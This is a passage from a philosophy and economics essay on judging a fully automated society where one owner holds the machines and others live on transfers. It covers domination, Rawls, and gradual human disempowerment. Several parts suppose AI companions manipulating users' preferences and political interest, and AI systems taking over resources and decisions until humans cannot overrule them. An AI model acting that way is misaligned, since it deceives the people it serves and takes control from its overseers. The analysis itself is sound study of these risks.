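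An adaptive preference is more damaging because it changes the ranking. Suppose the machinist says five years later that she would give up only 10, rather than 35, although her work, money and influence are the same. Her equivalent income has risen from 40 to 65, so After with transfers now counts as better for her than Before.

Researchers could keep using the answers she gave before she lost her job, but those answers would be wrong if she had feared retirement and later learned that her fear was mistaken. Her earlier answers also wouldn't help researchers assess her grandchildren, who have never had a job.

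The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that people care about which preferences they have, as well as whether they satisfy them. One could therefore ask the machinist whether she would rather be someone who wants a say but lacks one, or someone who has stopped wanting one. Many people would choose to keep wanting it. But Voorhoeve points out that these wider preferences can change too, which causes serious problems for a welfare measure based on them.

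### Markets when preferences are for sale

Economists' best-known theoretical defense of markets also depends on where preferences come from. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics gives conditions under which a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are that everything that matters has a price or an owner, nobody is big enough to move prices, and everyone can always gain from a little more of something.

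The proof supposes that some other allocation would be better for one person and no worse for anyone else. She would have bought her part of it if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than she can spend. Everyone else's part must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought something slightly better than what they have. The whole allocation would therefore cost more than the market value of everything the economy can produce, so the economy can't supply it.

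Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, published in April, notices what the theorem takes for granted about people. It treats their preferences as given, assumes that they do their own choosing, and treats machines as mere tools. AI could upset all of this by shopping on someone's behalf or by shaping what she wants. Perrier therefore makes each person's welfare depend on her goods, her rights over her own choices, and public institutions, and proves that the market is still efficient if:

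- society settles before trading begins whose welfare counts, including that of any AI systems;
- every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, or the law assigns or protects it;
- AI agents that choose for people want what those people want, or the cost of the difference enters the person's budget in a way that corrects the agent's choices;
- nobody manipulates another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation;
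- buyers can verify the origin, quality and liability terms of what they buy, and whether an AI product does what they intend;
- everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best they can afford, while tools play a fixed role;
- small changes in priced goods can always make each person better off, and her welfare has no sudden jumps.

Perrier also derives a limit, under some mathematical conditions, on how much worse off a badly aligned AI shopper can leave its user. If the AI values every affordable purchase within 3 units of the user's own valuation, it can leave her at most 6 units worse off than her best option would. The worst case is when it overrates what it buys by 3 and underrates the best alternative by 3.

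The condition about manipulation matters most for the 99. If the owner's AI companions make people want more of his products and less political influence, the theorem no longer shows that the result is efficient, even if goods are plentiful and cheap and everyone gets what they ask for. Perrier suggests taxes, liability rules or regulation as remedies. The condition about prices also looks doubtful in the example society, because a single owner of nearly all production could set prices himself.

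The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails one of them might still be efficient. Perrier does not prove that an economy meeting all of them can exist. Even if one did, efficiency is a weak standard. After could be efficient even without transfers, because any transfer would make the owner worse off.

The theorem also applies only to comparisons between allocations under the same institutions, with legally assigned and protected rights held fixed. If the 99 had lost their say over taxes, giving it back would change the institutions. Under the theorem, this would not count as an improvement that the market had failed to produce. Judging whether people should have more control therefore requires going back to a list of capabilities, or asking them.

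### Telling adaptation from a reasonable change of mind

Suppose surveys find that the 99 are content and have no interest in jobs or politics. A researcher would learn the most by giving some of them those options back. A lottery could offer ten people real jobs in a reopened workshop, or seats with voting power on the body that sets the transfers. If most of the winners accept gladly, their survey answers were probably adaptive. If they give it a fair try and go back to fishing, their contentment looks reasonable.

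Winners' preferences after the trial would also help show whether they had learned or adapted. On Elster's account, a preference that came from learning usually survives the loss of the option, while an adapted one reverts. Winners who loved the workshop and still ask for it a year after it closes have probably learned something about themselves. But addictions can last too, so a lasting preference doesn't prove learning.

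Where nobody can run a trial, Elster suggests some weaker signs of whether people have adapted their wants to their circumstances. Someone who stays out of work although jobs are open to her has not shaped her wants to fit necessity. People who still want many things they can't have are also less likely to have adapted in general, so some discontent among the 99 would be reassuring. A population that wants exactly what it has should arouse suspicion, unless people worked at becoming that way.

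He also proposes, tentatively, that losing an option should not reverse a person's ranking of two others. When the fox gives up on grapes, he should not start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Suppose the machinist used to prefer an elected council to an appointed one, and now has no vote. She might reasonably stop caring which is better. If she now insists that appointed councils are better, she may have adjusted her preference to fit what she has. But she may also have changed her mind because she has seen the appointed council run the buses on time, so this test alone can't show which happened.

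Colburn's account suggests telling people how their wants may have formed. Researchers could give some of the 99 people records of how their AI companions steered them away from political news, then ask again whether they want a say. A wish to stay out of politics deserves more weight if the person is untroubled by the records and gives good reasons for it than if the person is furious. Khader's warning also applies here, so the researchers should ask those who don't object what they think would happen if they spoke up.

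Most of these tests work only if people have real alternatives, and the owner may control whether they do. He would have little reason to reopen a workshop or hand out voting seats just to find out whether the 99 still wanted them.

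## Judging by whether anyone holds unchecked power over others

The owner in After with transfers may pay the 99 on the first of every month, reopen the workshop for anyone who misses it, and ask for nothing in return. But if he could stop paying whenever he liked, some philosophers would say the 99 are unfree, however pleasant their lives are.

These philosophers call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, not any modern party. Pettit, who has done the most to develop their view, traces it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) to the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. A slave depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*, and republicans call this kind of dependence domination. The Romans thought a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude his master gave him.

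### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses the example of slaves whose master could whip them for fun but generally leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and freer than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would also become freer over time. That seems wrong to many people, because he still has a master even though his skill has made his life better.

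Pettit defines a person as dominated in a choice when someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, so she can say what she likes at election time only because he lets her.

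Each of the 99 gets 65 of her 75 from the owner. If he can stop paying any of them, the machinist depends on his permission whenever she does something he might dislike, such as campaigning for a higher tax on him.

Ending a gift can interfere with the machinist's choices. Once her conduct can affect the payment, the owner can replace "go to the rally and keep my income" with "go to the rally and live on 10," whereas a stranger who gives her nothing removes none of her options. Pettit also wants the state to support people whose hard-earned skills a new technology has made redundant, partly so that nobody can exploit their plight to get them to sign contracts that put them under his power. In After without transfers, the owner could offer 65 a year for almost any service, and few of the 99 could afford to refuse. Republicans therefore have good reason to want the transfers, but they object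 to the owner's power to stop them.

### What would count as an adequate check

Republicans call a power arbitrary if it is unchecked, even if its holder, such as a master with very regular habits, uses it predictably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what a check has to be. On the procedural account, which Frank Lovett defends, effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned must reliably control the power, even if circumstances change. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Philip Pettit illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he isn't her master, because he is following her instructions.

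These accounts can differ on whether the owner holds unchecked power over the 99. Suppose he puts the transfers into a trust that he can't revoke, and independent judges make it pay everyone 65 a year forever under a formula he wrote. This would probably satisfy the procedural account, but it would not satisfy the democratic one, because the 99 have no say over the formula.

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much protection is enough. People should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, not on how they feel, so a woman who bravely defies the owner may still fail it. The protection need not be absolute. Pettit thinks the prospect of losing others' esteem can sometimes keep the rich from misusing their power. This seems a weak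 restraint on an owner who may want the good opinion of the 99 but needs nothing else from them.

We can test a check on the owner's power by asking what would stop him if he turned hostile tomorrow. To protect the transfers, each of the 99 would need a right to her payment that she could enforce in court. The courts and tax collectors would have to be able to work without his consent, money or machines. The rules would have to treat everyone alike, so that he could not single out a critic, and people would need a way to contest changes to the rules.

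### Standing as equals

The eyeball test connects Pettit's view with relational equality, which Elizabeth Anderson has championed. Relational equality aims for people to stand as equals in their dealings with one another, rather than to have equal amounts of something. Anderson also distinguishes three kinds of freedom, which emptywheel's *Freedom And Equality* summarizes. A person has negative freedom if nobody interferes with her, positive freedom if she has a rich set of opportunities, and republican freedom if she is not subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. The 99 could have plenty of negative and positive freedom but no republican freedom.

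Neither equal incomes nor a high minimum income would guarantee that people stand as equals. O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, imagines a society in which a small elite makes all decisions about investment and production. Transfers could equalize incomes, but the elite would still decide what the economy produces and what jobs exist. In the example society, the owner could share all income equally, giving everyone 1,074, and still decide which towns get new hospitals and what the machines build next.

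O'Neill adds that transfers can worsen inequality of status, because recipients may come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries and lose self-respect. This probably depends on how the state pays them. Few retirees seem ashamed of a public pension that everyone gets at 67, but someone who has to prove her need to an official every month may well feel humiliated.

### Rawls's objection to the welfare state

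In his late book *Justice as Fairness*, the political philosopher John Rawls rejected the form of the welfare state that he called welfare-state capitalism, though many readers took him to be defending the welfare state. *A property-owning democracy* (2010) quotes his complaint that this system "permits a small class to have a near monopoly of the means of production."

O'Neill divides Rawls's case against welfare-state capitalism into three charges. First, a few people control the economy and much of political life, so citizens do not have a fair chance of political influence. Second, governments show some concern for equal opportunity but do not adopt the policies needed to achieve it. Third, although governments may guarantee a decent minimum, they do not regulate inequality by a principle of reciprocity, such as Rawls's own principle that inequalities are allowed only if they benefit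 the worst off.

Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, an idea he took from the economist James Meade, though he thought a liberal form of socialism could also be just. A property-owning democracy keeps private property and markets but spreads ownership widely, taxes large gifts and inheritances, and limits the influence of money on politics. While a welfare state redistributes some income after the market has distributed it, a property-owning democracy spreads productive assets beforehand, so that people already own some when they enter the market.

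After with transfers is almost exactly what Rawls objected to. The minimum income is 50 percent above what people used to earn, and one person owns nearly all the machines. Raising the minimum would not address his complaint about who controls the economy. National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* argues that Rawls was ill-informed about how the American economy operates. That may weaken his case against present-day capitalism, but the near monopoly in the example society is an assumption of the example.

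Full automation would also remove part of his remedy. The assets that a property-owning democracy spreads include human capital, such as education and trained skills. A nurse in Before owned a productive asset that nobody could take from her. If machines do her work more cheaply, her training no longer gives her an independent income, and a government that wanted to spread productive assets would have to spread the machines themselves.

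An arrangement that met Rawls's objection would also have to spread ownership of a large share of the machines. If the 99 together owned about 6 percent, their dividends would replace the transfers exactly, and each would still have 75. But the owner would hold the other 94 percent, so he could outvote them on everything and might decide to reinvest all the profits and pay no dividends. If the 99 owned 51 percent and output stayed the same, each would have about 558, and together they could outvote him. Such an arrangement would therefore probably make the 99 much richer as well.

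O'Neill finds Rawls's argument about power and status convincing but is less sure of the one about opportunity. Heavy inheritance taxes and excellent public schools might give children equal chances even if ownership stayed concentrated within each generation. Those measures would do little for the 99 while the present owner was alive.

### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and some other philosophers doubt that domination adds anything to the ordinary idea of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think talking about domination is just a more obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference. On this view, a master reduces people's freedom because he will probably interfere sooner or later, and a master who almost certainly won't interfere reduces it very little.

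Suppose the owner pays out of kindness, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that he will stop. In a neighboring society, the law compels the owner to pay, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that the state will collapse and end the payments. Someone who cares only about probability will find the 99 equally secure in both societies. Pettit would say that both groups face a risk, but that the kindly owner's dependents can also complain that he has power over them.

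This answer to Carter and Kramer mostly restates the disagreement. They can still ask what is bad about the power beyond the risk that he will use it.

A better answer is that the risk may depend on what she does. Suppose the chance that the kindly owner will cut the machinist off is 1 percent if she keeps quiet and 30 percent if she campaigns against him. Campaigning lowers her expected income in the first year by about 19, a quarter of what she lives on. If she keeps quiet, as she probably will, the owner will almost never cut anyone off, and his record will make her look secure. In the neighboring society, she can campaign without changing the risk.

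Carter and Kramer's side can accept all of this, because it is still about probabilities. They would only have to count the chance of interference with anything she might do, not just with what she does. The two views would then disagree only about an owner who would stay kind however much he was provoked. I doubt that people judging real societies will meet many such owners, or be able to identify them. Even a 1 percent risk each year adds up to about a 40 percent chance that the payments will stop at least once in 50 years, and by then his children may own the machines.

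Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, keeps the republican idea but gives probability a larger role. Laborde treats people as unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that their freedom can sometimes depend on how likely they have good reason to think that interference is. If the 99 had good reason to fear the owner, this view could support calling them unfree even if he privately had no intention of harming them.

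### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, argues instead that familiar political ideas, including democracy and the rule of law, rest on people's claims not to stand below anyone else. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls concern about domination "an unstable amalgam" of concerns about protection from invasion and about social hierarchy. If he is right, we can explain what is wrong with having a kindly master by pointing to the slave's lower rank, without talking about domination.

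Kolodny also argues that republicans would have to find domination everywhere. The other 98 could gang up on the machinist and take her house, and if the mere possibility of this makes her unfree, then everybody is always unfree. Pettit replies that someone who has power over her now is different from a group that might come to have it. The 98 have no shared plan to attack her, and none of them can count on the others to join in, whereas the owner can act against her just by deciding to.

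Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, answers Kolodny with the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's account of domination. On this account, a power to interfere is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality, which is true of the owner's power but not that of a mugger who happens to catch someone alone. Kolodny responds that Gädeke's account is really an account of hierarchy, which would confirm his diagnosis.

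The choice between the two ideas matters if the law protects the 99 well. Suppose the owner can't touch anyone's payment, home or right to speak, but still decides which diseases the laboratories study and where the trains run. He may not be interfering with anyone's basic liberties, so a republican could struggle to explain what is wrong. Kolodny can say that the owner has far more power over their society than any of the 99. Kolodny's example is drivers who give lifts to White hitchhikers and never to Black ones. The drivers don't interfere with the Black hitchhikers' choices, but the White hitchhikers have greater power.

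Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or if egalitarian rules govern them. The owner's power is lasting and broad, and the 99 have nowhere else to go.

Pettit's main criticism is that inferiority, as Kolodny defines it, depends too much on attitudes. It exists only if the stronger party uses or welcomes his power or the weaker one submits to it. Pettit concludes that the owner could end it by sincerely regretting his position, and that the 99 could end it by refusing to feel afraid or grateful. He compares this to Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. By Kolodny's definition, her problem would be over if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted that power. Kolodny might dispute this reading, but it identifies a real weakness, because the owner could still cut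 the 99's income from 75 to 10 even if they stopped feeling grateful.

Someone judging automated societies can use both ideas. Domination better explains why the 99 need legal protection even from a nice owner, and inferiority explains why legal protection might not be enough. The two ideas also differ when a company owns the machines. Pettit thinks a company can dominate people. Kolodny thinks nobody can rank below a company, but the 99 could still rank below the people who run it.

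Neither idea covers every way the 99 could lose control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, republicans tend to think that only agents, meaning people or organized groups, can dominate. If competition among thousands of automated firms wiped out the profits that paid for the transfers, the 99 might be ruined without any agent having dominated them.

### Depending on a democratic state

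Transfers usually come from a government, and many people would deny that living on a state pension is like living on a rich man's favor. Pettit agrees, provided that citizens control the state in a way that protects each of them. He discusses three powers that could make a state a master: locking people inside its borders, treating similar people differently, and choosing laws regardless of what citizens think. Freedom to leave removes the first danger. The rule of law and independent courts guard against unequal treatment, and elections, lawsuits and protests limit what lawmakers can do.

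He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether these controls are strong enough. They pass if a person who loses out from a decision has good reason to think that a properly working system would have made it even if nobody in office were hostile to her. The machinist can call it bad luck if parliament cuts everyone's transfer from 65 to 60 after an open debate and a fair vote, but not if it cuts only the payments of a district that voted for the opposition.

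Kolodny argues that a people strong enough to control the state could also dominate any individual. In the example society, 51 of the 99 could vote to split the whole transfer budget among themselves and leave the other 48 none of it.

Pettit replies that the people are like a team with a few set plans, such as voting in elections or challenging a law in court. They can't jointly decide to do whatever they want. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. I think this answers Kolodny only if the constitution gives the 51 no plan for dispossessing the other 48. If a simple majority can change who qualifies for transfers, the 51 can do it with one ordinary vote. The rule that everyone gets the same amount should therefore be hard to amend.

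Officials can also hold unchecked power over others. A caseworker who can suspend a payment over a missed appointment has considerable power over the recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some republicans favor an unconditional basic income for this reason, though others disagree.

None of these protections will help much if the state depends on the owner. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who will control the people who control AI. In his extreme scenario, AI companies could deny a country access to critical systems, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. If the owner could switch off the software that the tax office and the police ran on, the government the 99 voted for would need his permission to pay them.

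### Are wage workers any freer?

Many present-day workers fail the eyeball test. The warehouse packer in Before had a supervisor who could cut her shifts if he disliked her, and she had rent to pay. A guaranteed income of 75 would let her quit.

Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that a right to exit or effective market power can keep people free in markets. A worker has a right to exit if she can afford to leave the labor market, and she has market power if employers need her enough to treat her well. *Freedom, exit and basic income* reports critics' objections that a modest basic income would hardly help people leave, and that standard employment contracts put workers under an employer's authority even if they can leave. A basic income might therefore reduce domination at work without eliminating it.

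The doubt about size does not apply to the 99, because 75 is more than they used to earn. They can easily leave an employer, but they may have no exit from whoever controls the transfers. Suppose that a fired worker in Before usually found another job within three months, losing about 12.5 in wages. Someone who permanently loses her transfer in After loses 65 every year, or 650 over a decade, and has no other payer to apply to.

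The 99 have also lost the power to strike, and a boycott would barely hurt the owner, since most of the money they spend comes from him.

So the comparison depends on whether the owner can stop the payment, and for whom. If he can stop it for one person at a time, each of the 99 has exchanged a boss she could leave for one she can't. If he can stop it only for everyone at once, he has less power to punish an individual critic, though he can still threaten them all. If each person has an enforceable right to the payment that doesn't depend on him, she is probably less subject to anyone's will than most wage workers are today.

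### Five ways to receive the same 65

All the arrangements in the table below would score the same on measures of income, because each of the 99 has an income of 75 in every arrangement. The arrangements differ in where 65 of that 75 comes from.

| Source of the 65 | Who could stop it | What the 99 could do |
|---|---|---|
| A gift from the owner | The owner, for anyone he chooses | Ask him to reconsider |
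| A state benefit with conditions | An official, for one person at a time | Appeal, if there is a fair tribunal |
| An equal legal payment, from a tax that the state can't collect without the owner's cooperation | The owner, for everyone at once | Vote and sue, perhaps win, and still go unpaid |
| An equal legal payment, from a tax that the state can collect without his help | A parliamentary majority, for everyone at once | Vote, sue and protest |
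| Dividends from a 6 percent stake in the machines | The owner, by reinvesting all the profits | Sell their shares, or sue if the law protects small shareholders |

The fourth arrangement best protects the 99 against losing their payments, although the owner still controls production. The dividends may look more secure than they are. openDemocracy notes that Aristotle, Cicero, Kant and Robespierre all thought that a person without enough property to guarantee his existence was not a citizen in his own right. They meant property that makes its owner independent, such as a farm that feeds a family. A small share in someone else's company doesn't do that, though a majority stake would come much closer.

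A republican would therefore prefer Before to After with transfers if the 65 is a gift, because workers in Before at least had something the owner needed. If the 99 have an enforceable right to the 65, or own most of the machines, the same republican could prefer After. It is harder to say how much income people should give up for this security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-domination as one good among others, and points out that people could be free of arbitrary power while known and impartial rules regulated their lives down to the smallest detail. Few would want to live like that. But in the example society, the 99 would lose nothing if the gift became a right, and an owner who is already generous would lose only the ability to change his mind.

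## Judging by who can still shape the future

Suppose the 99 win every protection a republican could ask for, so the owner can't bully anyone. He still decides how to use the other 93 percent of output, which could go into hospitals, data centers or space probes.

Some people judge a society by how far its people, including those not yet born, can still change its course. They think such a society is in decline, however well fed its members are, because most of them can no longer do this. By this standard, the 99 may have lost something even if none of them is poor, unhappy or at anyone's mercy.

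### Growth that hides a loss of influence

Strikes and boycotts are only a small part of people's influence over the economy. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and customers mostly have money because someone needs their work. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, so producers mostly have to make what people want, even if no one campaigns for it.

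Under relative disempowerment, people lose influence over the future while their living standards hold or rise. They might live well on transfers or shares while AI systems make more of the investment decisions and control more of the resources. Output would keep growing fast, but nearly all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing centers running calculations that no human understands or has any use for.

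Suppose the 99 all come to care about curing dementia, and each gives a tenth of her income to research. In Before, they raise 495, about 8 percent of output. In After with transfers, they raise about 743, which is 50 percent more but only 0.7 percent of output. Dementia research gets more money, but the 99 have far less influence over how the economy's output as a whole is used.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pattern in culture and politics. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI systems produced and selected most of what people read and watched. A government run largely by AI might deliver low crime, little corruption and good services. Elections would continue, but neither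 citizens nor politicians would have much effect on major decisions.

Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and producers might stop maintaining supply chains for goods that people need if other customers paid more. If this raised the cost of necessities tenfold, an income of 75 would buy only as much food and heating as 7.5 buys now. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap, so people might have plenty of entertainment but poor housing. A good measure of real income would detect absolute disempowerment, but it would record relative disempowerment as an improvement.

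### An owner or no owner

Kulveit and colleagues worry about power passing both to a few rich people and to AI systems that no human directs. AI systems can gain this power without rebelling. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper, and eventually nobody can follow the systems' work closely enough to overrule them.

The example society could move from one case to the other without any change in the 99's incomes. Suppose the owner leaves his machines to a foundation run by AI systems, with instructions to build ever larger telescopes, and the systems follow those instructions. The 99 still get 75 each, and the 100,000 that used to go to the owner pays for telescopes forever.

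While the owner lived, at least one person was getting what he wanted. Other people could argue with him, shame him or wait for him to die, and he probably liked some of the same things they did, such as clean rivers. The 99 can't count on any of this with the foundation. But a cruel owner could do far more harm than a telescope foundation, so control by a few humans isn't always better than control by no humans.

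The remedies also differ. Spreading ownership would help a great deal if the problem were that one person owns everything, but much less if 100 equal shareholders, each with 1,074 a year, left every decision to systems they couldn't understand. Someone who cares about influence might prefer a society with one rich owner who has to follow an elected council's investment plan.

### A rich society where nobody can rise

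L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that the main danger is a society that stops changing, because work has been the main way for people without money or power to get either. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) He is less worried about poverty and unequal consumption, and accepts that transfers could keep everyone comfortable.

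He argues that a rich person can easily buy a factory but often can't buy talent, because talent is rare and hard to recognize, and many of the best people care more about their mission than their pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. AI workers would remove this limit on what money can buy. Anyone with enough computers could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as she liked, and none of them would turn down the work because they preferred another project.

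L Rudolf L then considers how outsiders have risen. Investors could fund hundreds of startups run by AI instead of human founders. Human achievement in the hard sciences would end, and writers with a new view of the world would compete with a great many views generated by machines. Politics might change least, since voters probably want human politicians. The best case he can see is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway," with AI in place of oil. Anyone important there would owe their status to something they or a relative did before automation.

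The blogger Scott Alexander restates the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He argues that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn the same return and relative wealth will never change. Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to widen, because they think large investors will keep earning higher returns than small ones. On either forecast, people who start with less wealth never catch up with those who start with more.

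A social welfare function that adds up incomes, regardless of who receives them, doesn't measure this loss. The total is the same whichever of the two children inherits the owner's place. A lottery for the owner's place every generation would give the machinist's daughter a chance, but it wouldn't satisfy L Rudolf L either, because he wants outsiders to be able to succeed by doing something new and to change society in the process.

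New technology has displaced many elites that looked permanent. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The owner might also lose power if other machines turn out to matter more. But the entrepreneurs rose through talents that landowners couldn't easily copy, and the 99 would have no such advantage. New elites might therefore keep replacing old ones, but mainly from among people who already owned something.

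It is less clear how much this matters to the 99. Most people in Before never founded a company or led a movement, and many were content with the respect of their friends and neighbors, which they could still have. For them the loss is mostly that nobody like them can change things anymore.

### Wants that a modest income can satisfy

People often reply to L Rudolf L that people in a rich enough society will have all they need, so it hardly matters who owns the rest. This is true of some wants. A person can use only so many houses, and owning a whole planet would hardly make her more comfortable than owning half of one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, one of the 99 gains as much when her income rises from 75 to 150 as the owner does when his rises from 100,000 to 200,000. Many people think extra money loses its value even faster than the logarithm implies, although new inventions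 also give the rich new things to buy.

Other wants grow with the resources available. Someone who wants to protect wild land, relieve as much suffering as possible or settle other planets can always use more. She may not need to own anything if the people in control want the same things, but if they disagree with her, her share of resources matters a great deal. Suppose the 99 want to keep a forest and the owner wants to clear it. If each side spent all its income on the dispute, the 99 could outspend him about 5 to 1 in Before, but he could outspend them more than 13 to 1 in After with transfers.

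So automation gives the 99 more private comforts and helps them advance causes that the owner shares or ignores, but they lose wherever their plans for the world conflict with his. Few people have ever had reason to ask what they would do with a galaxy, so it is hard to say how many have such large ambitions.

Someone who cared only about shares of influence would also see little point in the transfers, because they raise the 99's share of income only from 1 percent to 7. But the same transfers raise the income of each of the 99 from 10 to 75. This criterion therefore needs to be used alongside one that measures people's incomes.

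### Why control by a few could harm later generations

Rose Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, gives some weight to the intuition that nobody should hand the future to a handful of people. She also offers more specific arguments but considers them more brittle.

One danger is tyranny. A democratic government needs broad support for its general direction, which usually stops small groups of extremists from committing mass atrocities. The Khmer Rouge had unchecked power and murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and a decent ruler may become worse once other people's interests are inconvenient to him and nobody can punish him for ignoring them.

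Even a kind ruler might cause lock-in by making some decision or set of values practically impossible to reverse. If the Romans had made their moral views permanent, slavery might still be normal. When many people share control, some are likely to question the accepted view, and their disagreements and experiments can make others think again. Hadshar grants that a ruler who cared about getting morality right might encourage more reflection than ordinary politics does, but such a ruler would draw on a narrower range of experience.

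Past tyrannies often ended when the ruler died, the subjects rebelled or a rival state invaded. Hadshar points out that AI could stop all three from ending a tyranny. A government of AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's values, people whose labor nobody needed could not bring it down by striking, and a single world power would have no rivals.

Whether a society can correct its rulers' errors can matter more than how often they make them. Suppose a bad decision takes 15 a year from each of the 99 places in society. The loss per place is 150 if voters reverse the decision after ten years, but 15,000 over a thousand years if nobody can ever reverse it. A ruler who made a tenth as many mistakes as the voters, but made them permanent, would do ten times as much damage. This argument seems more secure than the one about tyranny because it also applies to benevolent and competent rulers.

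### The case for letting a few decide

Hadshar also sets out the opposing case, though she doesn't find it very convincing. A ruler who was certain to stay in power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents. He might be unusually competent, or have taken power reluctantly because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI. A sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons.

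Someone who thinks competition is likely to kill everyone could reasonably accept an unelected ruler to prevent that. But regulation and international agreements might reduce the same dangers. 80,000 Hours also notes that a contest to become the sole ruler could make all the contestants more reckless.

Sharing control widely does not guarantee good decisions either. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens any better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

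Utilitarians can raise a more basic objection, because they don't value broad participation in decisions for its own sake. If civilization spreads beyond Earth, nearly all the well-being that ever exists may depend on how it uses the far greater resources there. One wise ruler might use them better than billions of voters who mostly want comfortable lives for themselves.

To test this reply, suppose 10 of the 100 people would use vast resources very well and the other 90 would waste them. If everyone gets an equal share, a tenth of the resources are used very well. If one person picked at random gets everything, there is a 10 percent chance that all the resources are used very well. The expected value is the same, so a utilitarian needs another reason to prefer either arrangement.

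One such reason is how the ruler gets the job. Someone who fought their way to the top may be less likely than average to be one of the 10, while someone chosen for their wisdom may be more likely. Trade could also matter. The 90 might sell most of their claims to distant resources for more comfort at home, and the 10 could then direct nearly everything without ruling anyone. This favors wide ownership, unless the most ambitious buyers have terrible plans.

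Variety may also matter. In a podcast summary, Wiblin reports the philosopher Will MacAskill's view that diversity has value in itself, and that further copies of the same kind of life add less and less. For example, if the value of each way of life is the square root of the resources spent on it, a ruler who spends 100 units on his favorite way of life creates a value of 10, while 100 people who each spend one unit on a different way of life create 100. The ruler could match this by funding all 100 ways of life, but he would have to think of them and want them to exist.

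A utilitarian can favor concentrated power if she has good reason to trust the person who would hold it. If she doesn't know who that will be, and the choice is permanent, she has utilitarian reasons to keep control widely shared.

### Why discounting and surveys miss the loss

Economists usually give future losses less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss of 1,000 two centuries from now counts for less than 3 today. If we simply add up the losses, the bad decision that causes a loss of 15 a year is a hundred times as harmful over a thousand years as over ten. With discounting at 3 percent, the thousand-year loss comes to about 500 and the ten-year loss to about 128, so the longer one counts as only about four times as bad.

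Fast growth shrinks future losses further. A standard formula for the discount rate is

r = δ + η × g,

where δ is the discount for time itself, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If an automated economy grows by 30 percent a year, the rate is 31 percent, and a dollar lost in 50 years counts for about one seven-hundred-thousandth of a dollar today.

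The formula makes sense for dollars, because losing one matters little to people who are vastly richer. But the 99's transfers might not grow with the economy, in which case the average growth rate is the wrong one to use for them. A lower discount rate wouldn't solve the whole problem, because if future people's consumption stays on track, the calculation counts their loss of influence as zero whatever the rate.

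Surveys of life satisfaction have a different limitation. They measure only how living people rate their current lives, and many of those who would lose most from lock-in have not been born. Equivalent income can account for lost political voice, but only at the value living people place on that voice. Surveys could also include a question about whether people feel they have a say, but those who get their news and advice from AI systems may be mistaken about whether they do.

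### What an indicator could track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture humans still create. They would also use the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether humans can understand it. They admit that nobody knows at what point a loss of influence becomes critical.

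Most of these figures show how much AI is doing, which is not quite the same as how little influence people have. A bank might let AI approve every loan under rules that the public could change, while a company that used no AI might ignore the public completely. A more direct measure would be what happens when people change their minds, such as whether a tax on machines passes within a few years if support for it rises from 40 to 60 percent.

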